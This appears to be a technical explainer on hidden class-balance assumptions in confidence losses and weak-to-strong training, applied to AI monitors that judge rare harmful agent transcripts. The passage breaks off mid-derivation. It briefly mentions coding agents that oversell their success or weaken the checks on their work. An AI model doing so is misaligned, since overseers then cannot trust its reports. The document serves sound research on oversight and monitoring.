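# Hidden class-balance assumptions in confidence losses and self-training for AI oversight

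## Background: imperfect supervisors, class priors and rare behaviour

Weak-to-strong training teaches a capable AI model, the student, using labels from a weaker or less reliable source, the supervisor. The supervisor may be a smaller model, or a person judging work they only partly understand. Because the supervisor's labels contain mistakes, researchers often give the student's own predictions more weight during training, for example by rewarding confidence or by running further rounds of training on the student's earlier answers. Many of these methods assume how common each class of example is, usually that half of all examples are positive. That is about right for a balanced benchmark of film reviews, but if the positive examples are sessions in which an AI agent does something harmful, and this happens in one session out of a hundred, the assumed rate is fifty times too high.

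### Why the supervisor may be the weaker party

Developers steer today's language models largely through human feedback. People rate a model's outputs, and training reinforces the ones they rate highly. This works only if the raters can tell good behaviour from bad. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code, which no human could reliably check for safety or even for whether it does what the user asked. Burns and colleagues hope that a strong model has already learned the relevant concepts from its general training, so that a weak supervisor need only draw them out. The danger is that the strong model instead learns to predict what the supervisor would have answered, including the supervisor's errors.

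Superhuman models are not available for such an experiment, so Burns and colleagues put a small model in the human's place. They first finetune (that is, further train) the small model on true labels and let it label a fresh set of examples. These are the weak labels. They then finetune a large model on the weak labels. Finally they finetune the same large model on true labels, which gives a ceiling for what it could have achieved. Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

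PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, report a typical case. On SciQ, a set of science questions, their GPT-2 supervisor scored 64.7%. A student with 14 billion parameters scored 77.9% when trained on the supervisor's labels and 93.4% when trained on true labels. Training on the supervisor's labels therefore closed 13.2 points of a 28.7-point gap, a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.46. A student that only matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that does worse has a negative PGR. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, found that plain weak-to-strong training often produces a student worse than its supervisor when the test data differ from the training data.

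In the original experiments, plain training of GPT-4 on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks. On the data OpenAI used to teach ChatGPT which of two replies people prefer, students usually recovered only about a tenth. The problem remains open, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists the oversight of capable systems by less capable ones among its research frontiers. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of the company's model Claude worked on the task as researchers. They raised PGR on a chat dataset to 0.97, where two humans had reached 0.23 after a week of tuning earlier methods, but their most effective method brought no statistically significant gain on a production model. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented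 production use, by a frontier laboratory, of the wider family of protocols for supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors.

### Labels, losses and thresholds

A supervisor may have to judge whether the record of an AI agent's session is harmful (1) or harmless (0). The supervisor can give a hard label, which is 0 or 1, or a soft label, which is a probability of harm such as 0.7. Soft labels preserve the supervisor's uncertainty, and Burns and colleagues used them for their language tasks.

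The student also outputs a probability, f. Training needs a number for how badly f fits the label y, and the standard choice is cross-entropy:

−[ y ln f + (1 − y) ln(1 − f) ]

If the label is 1, the cross-entropy loss is 0.11 for a prediction of 0.9 and 2.30 for a prediction of 0.1, so confident mistakes are penalised heavily. With a soft label of 0.7, the loss is lowest at f = 0.7. A student that minimised cross-entropy perfectly would therefore reproduce its supervisor's labels, and Burns and colleagues note that plain training with unlimited data should give a PGR of zero. The students in their experiments do better partly because training stops long before that point.

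Training with cross-entropy also makes the student's probabilities reflect the mix of classes in the training labels, whether or not anyone intended this. Most classifiers add a constant, the intercept, to every score before converting it to a probability. Once the intercept has fully converged in training, the student's average prediction on the training data equals the average label.

To turn probabilities into decisions, one sets a decision threshold and flags every session that scores above it. The resulting 0 or 1 is called a hardened prediction. A threshold of 0.5 makes sense only if both kinds of error are equally bad. If missing a harmful session is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the right threshold is 1/(1 + 19), or 0.05. This reasoning needs calibrated scores, meaning that of all sessions with a score of 0.3, 30% are harmful. In *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*,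 a study of medical decision tools, Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) point out that a calibrated score supports good decisions whatever the relative harm of the two errors. They add that calibration alone is of little use. A classifier that gives every patient the average risk is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help a doctor distinguish high-risk patients from low-risk ones.

### Ten thousand transcripts

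Weaker or cheaper models already judge the work of AI agents. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), write that language models now commonly review an agent's actions, its written reasoning, or both. The volume of material leaves little choice but to use AI. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, describe how the evaluation group METR investigated a swarm of agents involved in a hack. The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (word fragments) long. METR's team handed much of the reading to AI, spent roughly $400,000 on it, and remained unsure how far to trust the answers. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* applied AI judges to 8,600 real coding transcripts, looking for agents that oversold their success or weakened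 the checks on their work. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that how well many monitoring techniques work, and where they fall short, is still poorly understood.

Suppose a company holds 10,000 agent transcripts, of which 100 are harmful. Its supervisor flags 80% of the harmful transcripts (the true positive rate) and 5% of the harmless ones (the false positive rate). It therefore flags 80 harmful transcripts and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones, or 575 in total. Precision, the share of flagged transcripts that are harmful, is 80/575, or about 14%.

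The right-hand column below shows the same supervisor, with the same two error rates, on a set where half the transcripts are harmful.

| | 100 harmful of 10,000 | 5,000 harmful of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful transcripts flagged | 80 | 4,000 |
| Harmless transcripts flagged | 495 | 250 |
| Precision | 14% | 94% |
| Accuracy | 94.85% | 87.5% |
| Accuracy of flagging nothing | 99% | 50% |

Precision on the rare class falls sharply while accuracy rises. On the left, a supervisor that never flagged anything would be more accurate than the real one. PGR has the same problem when it is calculated from accuracy. If a student trained on true labels reached 99.5% accuracy on these transcripts, a student that called everything harmless would have a PGR of 0.89.

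### The base rate in the world and the prior in the loss

The base rate π is the actual share of transcripts that are harmful, here 1%. A class prior ρ is the share that a method assumes or enforces. Engineers sometimes set ρ deliberately, but more often it follows from how the training data was sampled or is built into the loss. For instance, the auxiliary confidence loss of Burns and colleagues, which rewards the student for agreeing with its own hardened predictions, counts half of each batch as positive. In a batch of 100 transcripts with one harmful example, such a rule marks 50 as harmful, at least 49 of them wrongly. The weak labels give a third share, because the supervisor flags 5.75% of the transcripts. Recovering π from that figure requires correcting for the supervisor's error rates.

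A class prior of one half is popular for good reasons. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, studied 303,814 yearly observations of pairs of countries, of which 1,042, or 0.34%, were at war. The wars carry most of the information, so a researcher who collects all of them and a small random sample of the peaceful pairs loses little precision in the estimates and can save up to 99% of the variable cost of gathering data. When both classes are equally easy to collect, sampling them in equal numbers is often close to the best design. However, King and Zeng say that researchers who sample this way must then correct the estimated probabilities for the true share of each class.

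Benchmark builders balance their data, which makes the correction unnecessary. Burns and colleagues dropped examples at random from any dataset in which one class exceeded 55%, and they balanced the test sets too, so that guessing scores 50%. Lang and colleagues kept equal numbers of right and wrong answers per question. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the full account of the Anthropic experiment, Wen, Qiu and colleagues balanced the labels of their coding problems at every level of difficulty, to stop a model from inferring the label from the difficulty. This is sensible test design, but it makes π one half, so a loss that assumes one half is correct on these data. The results therefore don't show how the same loss performs when π is 1%.

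### Changing a classifier's prior

A probability from a classifier mixes two things: the evidence in the transcript, and how common harmful transcripts were where the classifier learned. Bayes' rule separates them neatly on the scale of log-odds, where a probability p becomes ln(p/(1 − p)), because there the evidence and the prior simply add. To move a classifier from an old prior to a new one, add the new prior's log-odds to the log-odds of the score and subtract the old prior's:

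new log-odds = score's log-odds + ln(ρ_new/(1 − ρ_new)) − ln(ρ_old/(1 − ρ_old))

If a classifier with a 50% prior gives a transcript a score of 0.9, the log-odds of harm are 2.20. Changing the prior to 1% means subtracting the old prior's log-odds, which are 0, and adding the new prior's, which are −4.60. The result is −2.40, or a probability of about 0.08. In plain odds, 9 to 1 in favour of harm, multiplied by 1 to 99, gives 1 to 11. The evidence in the transcript is as strong as before, but the probability of harm is lower because the prior is lower. Whether to flag the transcript depends on how serious a missed harm is relative to a false alarm. At a threshold of 0.5 the transcript would not be flagged, but at the earlier threshold of 0.05 a human should still read it.

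A flag from the supervisor in the example multiplies the odds of harm by 80/5, or 16. This raises the odds from 1/99 to 16/99, so the supervisor's precision is about 14%.

King and Zeng give the rule as a correction to the intercept of a logistic regression, which leaves every other coefficient unchanged. Epidemiologists trace it to a 1979 paper, and econometricians trace it to a 1977 paper that credits an unpublished comment by Daniel McFadden. A better classifier still needs the correction. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) works through a case in which the best possible classifier for balanced classes gives miscalibrated probabilities once one class grows to 80%.

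The rule holds exactly only under label shift, where the base rates change but the distribution of examples within each class does not. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, give the example of a model trained to detect pneumonia from chest X-rays when 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January, it diagnoses 5% of patients with pneumonia. An outbreak changes how many people are ill but not how the disease looks on an X-ray, so the model, which still assumes the old base rate, probably undercounts the cases. Under covariate shift, by contrast, the mix of X-rays changes but the chance of pneumonia given a particular X-ray stays the same, so a correct classifier needs no adjustment.

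For agent transcripts, label shift means that harmful sessions look the same whether they make up 1% of the data or half. This assumption fails if a company fills out its harmful class with staged misbehaviour that is cruder than what agents do in practice. Tasche (2025), in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers*, shows that without some assumption about the kind of shift, many different adjustments bring the average score to the desired base rate, and the base rate alone is not enough to choose between them.

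Scores must also be calibrated under the old prior before they are adjusted to a new one. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes that classifiers are often over-confident. Even slight over-confidence can cause a large error after the adjustment. If a classifier reports 0.99 where the evidence justifies 0.9, moving from a 50% prior to a 1% prior gives 0.5 instead of 0.08.

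AUROC, a popular measure, is unaffected by errors in the assumed class prior. It is the probability that a random harmful transcript gets a higher score than a random harmless one, with ties counting half, so it depends only on the order of the scores. Changing the prior shifts all log-odds by the same amount and preserves that order, and Tasche proves that AUROC stays the same under label shift. A student whose probabilities are ten times too high can therefore have the same AUROC as one whose probabilities are correct.

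If a wrong prior only adds a constant to every log-odds, anyone who knows both priors can correct for it after training. A prior inside a loss can also change the order of the scores, because it helps determine which transcripts the student treats as harmful during training, and the student's next predictions depend on that choice. Adding a constant cannot correct the order. If the training data and the tests are both balanced, the assumption is true throughout the experiment and the damage appears only later, on real traffic. When does an assumed class balance change what the student learns without anyone noticing?

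## Why rewarding confidence calls for an assumption about class balance

Researchers working on semi-supervised learning rewarded classifiers for confidence long before anyone trained a strong model on a weaker model's labels. In semi-supervised learning, a person labels a few examples and the classifier also trains on a much larger unlabeled set. The early methods are simple enough to work through by hand, which makes it easy to see why a class prior becomes necessary.

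### Entropy minimization

In *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*, Grandvalet and Bengio (2004) begin by pointing out that unlabelled data can't help train a classifier without an assumption about how examples' features relate to their classes. If a transcript is unlabelled, for example, we know only that it is either harmful or harmless. A classifier's probabilities for the two always sum to 1, so every prediction fits what we know equally well.

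Grandvalet and Bengio assume that the classes barely overlap, so that a good classifier is almost always sure of its answer. They measure how unsure it is by the entropy of its predictions. For a predicted probability of harm f, this is

h(f) = −f ln f − (1 − f) ln(1 − f)

Entropy is 0.693 at f = 0.5, 0.325 at 0.9, 0.056 at 0.99, and 0 when f is exactly 0 or 1. The training loss adds it, with a weight λ, to the usual cross-entropy on the labelled examples:

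Σ_labelled cross-entropy(y, f) + λ Σ_unlabelled h(f)

The entropy h(f) is a cross-entropy with the classifier's own prediction as the label. Grandvalet and Bengio point out that self-training minimises this loss with λ = 1. Self-training can also let the class shares drift from round to round, but the loss already has a problem in the first round.

Entropy is never negative, so the unlabelled part of the loss cannot fall below 0. It reaches 0 whenever the classifier is certain about every transcript, whether it calls them all harmless, calls them all harmful, or gets every one right. For ten transcripts, all 1,024 possible sets of certain answers have an entropy of 0. The constant answer is by far the easiest to reach, because the classifier only has to lower its intercept until every score is close to 0, whereas the correct answers require features that separate the classes.

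The labelled examples discourage giving every transcript the same label, but a large unlabelled set can outweigh them. Giving a labelled harmful transcript a 0.01 probability of being harmful adds 4.6 to the loss. With 10,000 unlabelled transcripts and λ = 1, lowering the average entropy by 0.01 reduces the loss by 100, which offsets about 22 such errors. Mann and McCallum (2007), in *Simple, Robust, Scalable Semi-supervised Learning via Expectation Regularization*, report that entropy minimization is unstable when labels are few and unlabelled data plentiful, and that it then favours solutions that give every example the same label. With no labels at all, a classifier can reduce its entropy simply by removing decision boundaries, as Gomes, Krause and Perona (2010) note in *Discriminative Clustering by Regularized Information Maximization*.

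### The cluster assumption

The loss is still useful because classifiers usually can't be certain everywhere. If a penalty keeps the weights small, the predicted probability changes gradually from 0 to 1, leaving a band of uncertain predictions around the decision boundary. Every unlabelled example inside the band adds to the loss, so training moves the boundary to where examples are sparse. This helps if the cluster assumption holds, meaning that each class forms its own dense cluster with a gap between them.

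Joachims (2006), in a chapter of *Semi-Supervised Learning*, illustrates this with six short documents. Some contain words such as "nuclear", "physics" and "atom", others "parsley", "basil" and "salt", and only the first and last documents have labels. The first and third share no informative word, but a reader would still put them in the same class because their words occur together in other documents.

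Grandvalet and Bengio tested their loss on two artificial classes of equal size, with up to 100 unlabelled examples for each labelled one. Logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, had an average error rate of 14.9% when it ignored the unlabelled data, 14.1% with the entropy term, and 10.4% when it had every label. They then redrew the true boundary through the middle of each cluster, which breaks the cluster assumption. Cross-validation, a way of choosing settings by testing on held-out labelled data, set λ close to zero, and the unlabelled data did no harm. But cross-validation needs enough labelled examples of both classes to detect harm. The classes were also balanced in their test on real data, which used photographs of seven facial expressions.

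The cluster assumption alone doesn't prevent collapse, since the emptiest place for a boundary is outside the data altogether.

### Fixing the number of positives

The same difficulty arises with support vector machines, classifiers that separate two classes by the widest possible margin. A transductive (or semi-supervised) version counts the unlabelled examples in the margin as well. In the form that Chapelle, Sindhwani and Keerthi (2008), in *Optimization Techniques for Semi-Supervised Support Vector Machines*, study, each example x gets a score o = w·x + b, where w holds the weights and b is the intercept. A positive score means class +1 and a negative score means class −1. Training minimises

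½‖w‖² + C Σ_labelled max(0, 1 − y·o)² + C* Σ_unlabelled max(0, 1 − |o|)²

where C and C* weight the labelled and unlabelled examples. The unlabelled term is 1 for an example on the boundary and 0 for an example whose score is at least 1 on either side, so it rewards confidence much as low entropy does. If all the weights are 0 and the intercept is −1, every example gets the score −1. The weight term and the unlabelled term both vanish, and the only cost left is 4C for each labelled positive. Joachims writes that in text classification the widest margin typically comes from putting all the test documents in one class, and concedes that this "indicates a problem" with the approach.

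His remedy, introduced with his 1999 implementation, is a balance constraint. The user specifies the class prior ρ, and the algorithm must satisfy

(number of unlabelled examples with a positive label) / (number of unlabelled examples) = ρ

The algorithm first trains on the labelled examples alone, ranks the unlabelled ones by score and labels the top fraction ρ as positive. It then looks for a positive and a negative example whose labels it can swap to lower the loss, swaps them, retrains and repeats. Each swap leaves the number of positives unchanged, so the data can influence which examples are labelled positive but not how many.

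Users rarely know the true share, and Chapelle and colleagues measured how much a wrong one raises the error rate. One of their tasks was to tell each of ten handwritten digits from the other nine, with 50 labelled images out of 2,007. When they gave Joachims's algorithm the true share of each digit, its error rate was 15.5%, against 20.7% for an ordinary support vector machine trained on the labelled images. When they estimated the share from the labelled images instead, its error rate was 24.4%, against 24.2% for the ordinary machine, so the unlabelled data no longer helped. If a digit makes up a tenth of the data, 50 random labels include five examples of it on average, and three or seven are quite common. On a task with two newsgroups, estimating the share raised the error rate only from 8.1% to 9.2%.

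Rarer classes make this worse. If 1% of transcripts are harmful, a random sample of 100 labelled transcripts contains no harmful ones 37% of the time. The estimated prior is then 0, so the constraint meant to prevent collapse instead requires the classifier to label every transcript harmless.

For algorithms that cannot easily enforce an exact count of positives, Chapelle and colleagues describe a looser constraint that sets the average score. They shift the data so that the unlabelled examples average zero, and fix the intercept at 2ρ − 1, which is 0 for a prior of one half and −0.98 for a prior of 1%. King and Zeng correct the intercept after training, but here it stays fixed while the algorithm fits the weights, so a wrong prior can affect the weights too.

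### Matching known proportions

Mann and McCallum replace the fixed count with a penalty. Their method, expectation regularization, compares the classifier's average prediction on the unlabelled data, f̄, with proportions that the designer supplies. For two classes the penalty is

KL(ρ ‖ f̄) = ρ ln(ρ/f̄) + (1 − ρ) ln((1 − ρ)/(1 − f̄))

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is 0 when f̄ equals ρ and grows without limit as f̄ approaches 0, so a classifier can't label everything harmless with certainty. *Generalized Expectation Criteria for Semi-Supervised Learning with Weakly Labeled Data* (Mann and McCallum, 2010) later extended the idea to other expectations about the unlabelled data.

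The penalty does not require confident predictions. If 1% of transcripts are harmful, a classifier can minimize the penalty by giving every transcript a probability of 0.01, which does not separate harmful transcripts from harmless ones. Mann and McCallum occasionally saw such flat solutions and suggested sharpening the predictions to avoid them, although the setting they chose for two-class problems leaves the predictions unchanged.

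In a two-class task on protein structure with 83,000 examples, a classifier trained on 1,000 labels alone was 65.4% accurate. Adding entropy minimization lowered accuracy to 58.3%, even though the entropy term was weighted down in proportion to the amount of unlabelled data. Adding expectation regularization instead left accuracy at 65.4%, and with only 100 labels it raised accuracy from 56.7% to 58.5%. Using both terms together gave 66.3% accuracy, but on most of the other datasets the combination did no better than expectation regularization alone.

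Mann and McCallum obtained these results using the true class proportions, which they computed from the data. They also tested wrong proportions on a task of recognising names in text, where the largest of nine classes made up 84% of examples. Assuming 80% instead made almost no difference, and assuming 61% reduced accuracy only slightly. This is encouraging, but assuming 61% overestimates the combined share of the other eight classes by a factor of only 2.4 (39% instead of 16%), whereas assuming one half when the base rate is 1% is a fiftyfold overestimate. Overall accuracy is also a poor measure of performance on the small classes.

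### Information maximization

A third remedy derives confidence and balance from a single quantity. Bridle, Heading and MacKay (1991), in *Unsupervised Classifiers, Mutual Information and 'Phantom Targets'*, wanted to train a classifier with no labels at all. They proposed that its answers should carry as much information as possible about its inputs, and they measured this by mutual information. If p(c|x) is the probability that the classifier gives class c for example x, and p̄(c) is the average of that probability over all n examples, the mutual information is

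I = (1/n) Σ_x Σ_c p(c|x) ln( p(c|x) / p̄(c) )

The logarithm of the ratio is ln p(c|x) − ln p̄(c), so the sum splits in two:

I = (1/n) Σ_x Σ_c p(c|x) ln p(c|x) − (1/n) Σ_x Σ_c p(c|x) ln p̄(c)

The part with ln p(c|x) is the average entropy of the predictions with a minus sign. In the other part, ln p̄(c) is the same for every example, so averaging p(c|x) over the examples just gives p̄(c), and what remains is the entropy of the average prediction. For two classes, therefore,

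I = h(f̄) − (1/n) Σ h(f)

Mutual information is the entropy of the average prediction, h(f̄), minus the average entropy of the predictions. Bridle and colleagues called this criterion "firm but fair". Subtracting the average entropy rewards firm predictions, as Grandvalet and Bengio's loss does. The balance term h(f̄) is 0 if the classifier gives every example the same answer with certainty, so collapsing to one answer no longer gives the best score.

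The balance term also introduces a class prior. The slope of h(f̄) is ln((1 − f̄)/f̄), which is positive below one half, zero at one half and negative above it. The slope is steepest for the rarest classes, reaching 4.6 at f̄ = 0.01, so the training objective rewards adding positives most when there should be few of them.

Bridle and colleagues showed how strong this effect can be by training a ten-class classifier on 30 points drawn from a single round cloud, which has no natural classes. The classifier divided the cloud into regions with roughly equal numbers of points. They warn that, for a flexible classifier, any confident division into groups of similar size, however implausible, reaches the objective's maximum.

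Gomes and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for complicated boundaries. The penalty can override the pull towards equal classes. On a toy dataset with three clusters they started with 50 categories, and training emptied all but three. They also rewrote the balance term in a way that shows the prior inside it. For two classes,

h(f̄) = ln 2 − KL(f̄ ‖ ½)

Maximising the entropy of the average prediction is thus the same as minimising its divergence from an even split. Since many tasks have classes of different sizes, Gomes and colleagues allow any other distribution in place of the even one. With a prior ρ, and leaving out the complexity penalty, the score to maximise becomes

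−(1/n) Σ h(f) − KL(f̄ ‖ ρ)

Mann and McCallum's penalty, KL(ρ ‖ f̄), compares the same two quantities in the opposite order, which matters for rare classes. It is infinite for a classifier that calls every transcript harmless with certainty, whereas Gomes and colleagues' penalty for that classifier is only −ln(1 − ρ), or 0.01 when ρ is 1%. Under Gomes and colleagues' score, a classifier that is right about every transcript with 99% confidence gets −0.06, while the one that calls everything harmless gets a higher score of −0.01. So even with the correct prior, this score can favour collapse unless labelled examples prevent it.

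Later work has kept the basic criterion. Zhang and Boykov describe it in terms of "decisiveness" and "fairness" in *Discriminative Entropy Clustering and its Relation to K-means and SVM* (2023). They also prove that decisiveness leads to wide margins, which links the criterion to support vector machines.

### Ten transcripts, one of them harmful

The table compares four ways of answering for ten transcripts, one of which is harmful. The last two columns use the true base rate, 0.1, as the prior.

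| Answers | Average entropy (lower is better) | Mutual information (higher is better) | Information maximization with prior 0.1 (higher is better) | Expectation regularization penalty (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: one harmful, nine harmless | 0 | 0.325 | 0 | 0 |
| Five harmful, five harmless | 0 | 0.693 | −0.511 | 0.368 |
| All harmless | 0 | 0 | −0.105 | infinite |
| Probability 0.1 for every transcript | 0.325 | 0 | −0.325 | 0 |

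Entropy alone does not distinguish the three certain answers. Mutual information rules out the constant answer but ranks the equal split first, with more than twice the score of the correct answer. At least four of the equal split's five alarms are false.

In practice, an equal split would probably cut through the cluster of harmless transcripts and leave some predictions unsure, but this often doesn't change the ranking. A classifier that labels three transcripts harmful and three harmless, and gives the other four a probability of 0.5, still scores 0.416. When 1% of transcripts are harmful, the correct answers score 0.056, while a classifier that answers 0.5 for nine transcripts in ten and labels the rest with certainty, half harmful and half harmless, scores 0.069.

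When the prior is the true base rate, the correct answers get the best score in both of the last columns. Expectation regularization gives the flat answer the same score, because it doesn't reward confidence. Neither method can identify the harmful transcript, because all ten ways of labeling exactly one transcript harmful score the same. Identifying it requires information from the labels and the clusters in the data.

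A model trained with a loss that rewards confidence but has no balance term can therefore put every example in one class. Adding a balance term requires a value for each class's share of the examples. Joachims takes this value from the user or the labelled examples, and Mann and McCallum take it from the designer's knowledge or labelled examples. Bridle and colleagues build a share of one half into their formula. The auxiliary confidence loss of Burns and colleagues also builds in one half, because it hardens the student's predictions at the median of each batch.

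## The auxiliary confidence loss, step by step

Burns and colleagues designed the auxiliary confidence loss for a student that already understands the task better than its supervisor. The loss is meant to let the student keep its own answer where the two disagree. It is closely related to entropy minimization, and without a balance rule it can collapse in the same way.

### The formula and its best prediction

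For a single transcript, let f be the student's probability of harm and w the weak label. The hardened prediction f̂ is 1 if f lies above a threshold t, and 0 otherwise. The loss is

(1 − α) · CE(f, w) + α · CE(f, f̂)

where CE(f, y) is the cross-entropy −[ y ln f + (1 − y) ln(1 − f) ]. The weight α sets how much the student's own answer counts. At α = 0 the loss is plain training on weak labels. Burns and colleagues start there and raise α in a straight line over the first 20% of training, up to 0.75 for their largest students and 0.5 for the others. During this warm-up the weak labels do most of the teaching, which gives the student time to find out what the task is before its own answers start to count.

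Burns and colleagues set the threshold t separately for each batch so that exactly half of the examples lie above it. They trained on batches of 32, so every batch yields 16 hardened labels of 1 and 16 of 0, regardless of the batch's true class balance.

Cross-entropy is linear in the label y, so the two terms merge into one:

(1 − α) · CE(f, w) + α · CE(f, f̂) = CE(f, y*), with y* = (1 − α) w + α f̂

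To find the best prediction, differentiate with respect to f:

−y*/f + (1 − y*)/(1 − f) = 0, which gives f = y*

The loss is therefore lowest when the student predicts (1 − α) times the weak label plus α times its own hardened prediction. This calculation treats f̂ as a constant, which is safe because a small change in f does not change f̂ unless f is right at the threshold. Burns and colleagues also write the loss in this merged form and note its similarity to older "bootstrapping" methods, which mix a model's own predictions into noisy labels.

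The slope of the merged loss with respect to the student's log-odds is f − y*, so training pushes each transcript's score towards its target, and pushes harder the further the score is from the target.

### When rank alone decides the class

At α = 0.75, a transcript in the top half of its batch has a target of 0.75 + 0.25w, which is between 0.75 and 1. A transcript in the bottom half has a target of 0.25w, which is between 0 and 0.25. The weak label therefore cannot move a transcript's target across 0.5.

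A transcript might have a weak label of 0.02, meaning almost certainly harmless, and a student score of 0.03. If most of the batch scores below 0.03, this transcript is in the top half, and its target is 0.25 × 0.02 + 0.75 = 0.755. The loss then pushes the student towards classifying the transcript as harmful, even though both models scored it as almost certainly harmless. The reverse happens to a transcript with a weak label of 0.98 that lands in the bottom half, where the target of 0.245 pushes the student towards classifying it as harmless.

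With α = 0.5, the setting for smaller students, the first transcript's target is 0.51 and the second's is 0.49. Rank still determines which side of 0.5 each target falls on, but only by 0.01. Weak labels can overrule rank only while α is below 0.5, which for the largest students is the first 13% of training.

After that point the ranking tends to reinforce itself. Suppose a student has reached all its targets at α = 0.75. Everything in the top half now scores at least 0.75 and everything in the bottom half at most 0.25, so the same transcripts come out on top next time. This is true of any division into halves, including wrong ones. Real training is less rigid, because batches change and a network learns some divisions much more easily than others, but the ranking at the end of the warm-up still has a lot of influence. On balanced data this helps if the weak labels have taught the student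 a mostly correct ranking, because the loss sharpens that ranking and lets the student override the supervisor's remaining errors. But if 1% of transcripts are harmful, no division into halves is correct.

The rule also shifts the student's average prediction. Over a batch, the mean target is (1 − α) times the mean weak label, plus α/2. The supervisor in the running example flags 5.75% of transcripts, so with hard labels and α = 0.75 the mean target is 0.25 × 0.0575 + 0.375, or 0.39. A student whose intercept has converged would predict an average probability of harm of 39%, though only 1% of transcripts are harmful.

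A reviewer could flag fewer transcripts by requiring a higher score, but this would only partly help. With hard weak labels and α = 0.75, the only possible targets are 1, 0.75, 0.25 and 0. A student that reproduced them exactly would score 1 only on transcripts that the supervisor flagged and that also ranked in the top half. Flagging only scores above 0.9 would then return a subset of the supervisor's flags and miss every harmful transcript that the supervisor missed. To find those, the reviewer needs the student to rank harmful transcripts above harmless ones among the top-half transcripts that the supervisor didn't flag, but these all have the same target, 0.75. Any order the student keeps among them comes from something other than the targets, and the forced labels may also damage the features it relies on.

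### Three ways to set the threshold

The paper uses the half-batch rule, but the code that Burns and colleagues released with it uses a different one, and comes with a warning that its settings differ from the paper's. In each batch, the code averages the weak labels and gives a hardened label of 1 to that share of the examples, choosing those the student scores highest. If the weak labels average 0.3, roughly the top 30% become positive. The code also has its own schedule for α, which rises to a tenth of its full value over the first tenth of training, then jumps to the full value, 0.5 by default.

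The third rule comes from EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiment with open models. It processed one example at a time and summed the gradients over 32 examples before each update, so it never had a whole batch of scores to compare. It therefore set the threshold to the median of the student's 32 most recent predictions. When scores are stable, about half of all examples lie above that median, so the class prior is again one half. However, the number above the threshold can vary in any stretch of 32 examples, and the threshold lags slightly when scores are rising or falling.

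Only 100 of the 10,000 transcripts are harmful, but the half-batch rule labels 5,000 as harmful. Even if the student ranks every harmful transcript above every harmless one, 4,900 of those labels are wrong. Precision is therefore at most 2%, compared with 14% for the supervisor that the student was supposed to improve on. The running median gives about the same result.

The rule in the released code does much better. If the supervisor gives hard labels, the code labels 575 transcripts harmful, the same number the supervisor flagged. Its precision can then be at most about 17%. The excess over the 100 transcripts that are actually harmful comes from the supervisor's false positives, which bias any simple average of weak labels.

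OpenAI's code trains on soft labels, though, which makes the batch size matter. Suppose the supervisor's soft labels are calibrated, at 0.139 for transcripts it would flag and 0.002 for the rest, so that they average exactly 1%, the true base rate. In a batch of 32, 1% is 0.32 of a transcript, which the code has to turn into a whole number. It sorts the 32 scores, which leaves 31 gaps between neighbours, and places the threshold 1% of the way down from the highest score. If no scores are tied, the number of positives is then 31 times the mean weak label, rounded up. Soft labels are in practice never exactly 0, so there is always at least one positive. The smallest share of positives the code can assign is therefore 1/32, or about 3%, three times the base rate.

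Most batches contain no harmful transcripts, since the probability that 32 random transcripts are all harmless is 0.99³², or 72%. In those batches, the code gives a hardened label of 1 to the harmless transcript that the student scores as most likely to be harmful. A pass through the data has about 313 batches and so about 313 positive labels. At most about 86 of them can be correct, because only about 86 batches contain a harmful transcript. The other harmful transcripts, about 14, share a batch with one of those 86 and get a hardened label of 0.

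| Threshold rule | Labelled harmful, of 10,000 | Highest possible precision |
|---|---|---|
| Half of each batch | 5,000 | 2% |
| Median of the last 32 predictions | about 5,000 | about 2% |
| Mean weak label, hard labels | 575 | 17% |
| Mean weak label, calibrated soft labels, batches of 32 | about 313 | 28% |

Larger batches lower the floor slowly. With 100 transcripts in a batch, the floor is 1%, which equals the base rate, yet 37% of batches still contain no harmful transcript. With 1,000 in a batch, about 10 are harmful, give or take 3, and a rule that marks 10 is usually close. Few people have the compute to finetune a large model with batches that size. A running record of scores like EleutherAI's would achieve a similar effect with less compute, since it can hold thousands of past scores with almost no overhead and the threshold doesn't have to be the median.

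The half-batch rule forces some errors even on perfectly balanced data. A random batch of 32 contains exactly 16 positives only 14% of the time, and the count differs from 16 by 2.2 on average. A student that ranked every example correctly would therefore still get about 7% of its hardened labels wrong. These errors do little damage because they fall on the examples nearest the median and go in both directions, so they largely cancel out over many batches. At a base rate of 1%, 49% of the labels are wrong, and every error is a harmless transcript marked as harmful.

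### The product loss

Burns and colleagues also tried a loss that needs no threshold. For each class, they multiply the student's probability by the supervisor's, rescale so that the results sum to 1, and use that as the training label:

target = f·w / [ f·w + (1 − f)(1 − w) ]

The target's odds are the student's odds times the supervisor's odds. If both models give a probability of 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1, the target has odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of 0.94. When the two models agree, the target is therefore more confident than either of them. If one gives 0.8 and the other 0.2, the target is 0.5.

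It looks free of any class prior, but one is there. Suppose the student and the supervisor are independent within each class, meaning that among harmful transcripts the student's score carries no information about the supervisor's, and the same among harmless ones. Let R_f be the strength of the student's evidence, that is, how much more often a harmful transcript produces such a score than a harmless one does, and let R_w be the same for the supervisor. If both models are calibrated, Bayes' rule gives

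student's odds = R_f · π/(1 − π)

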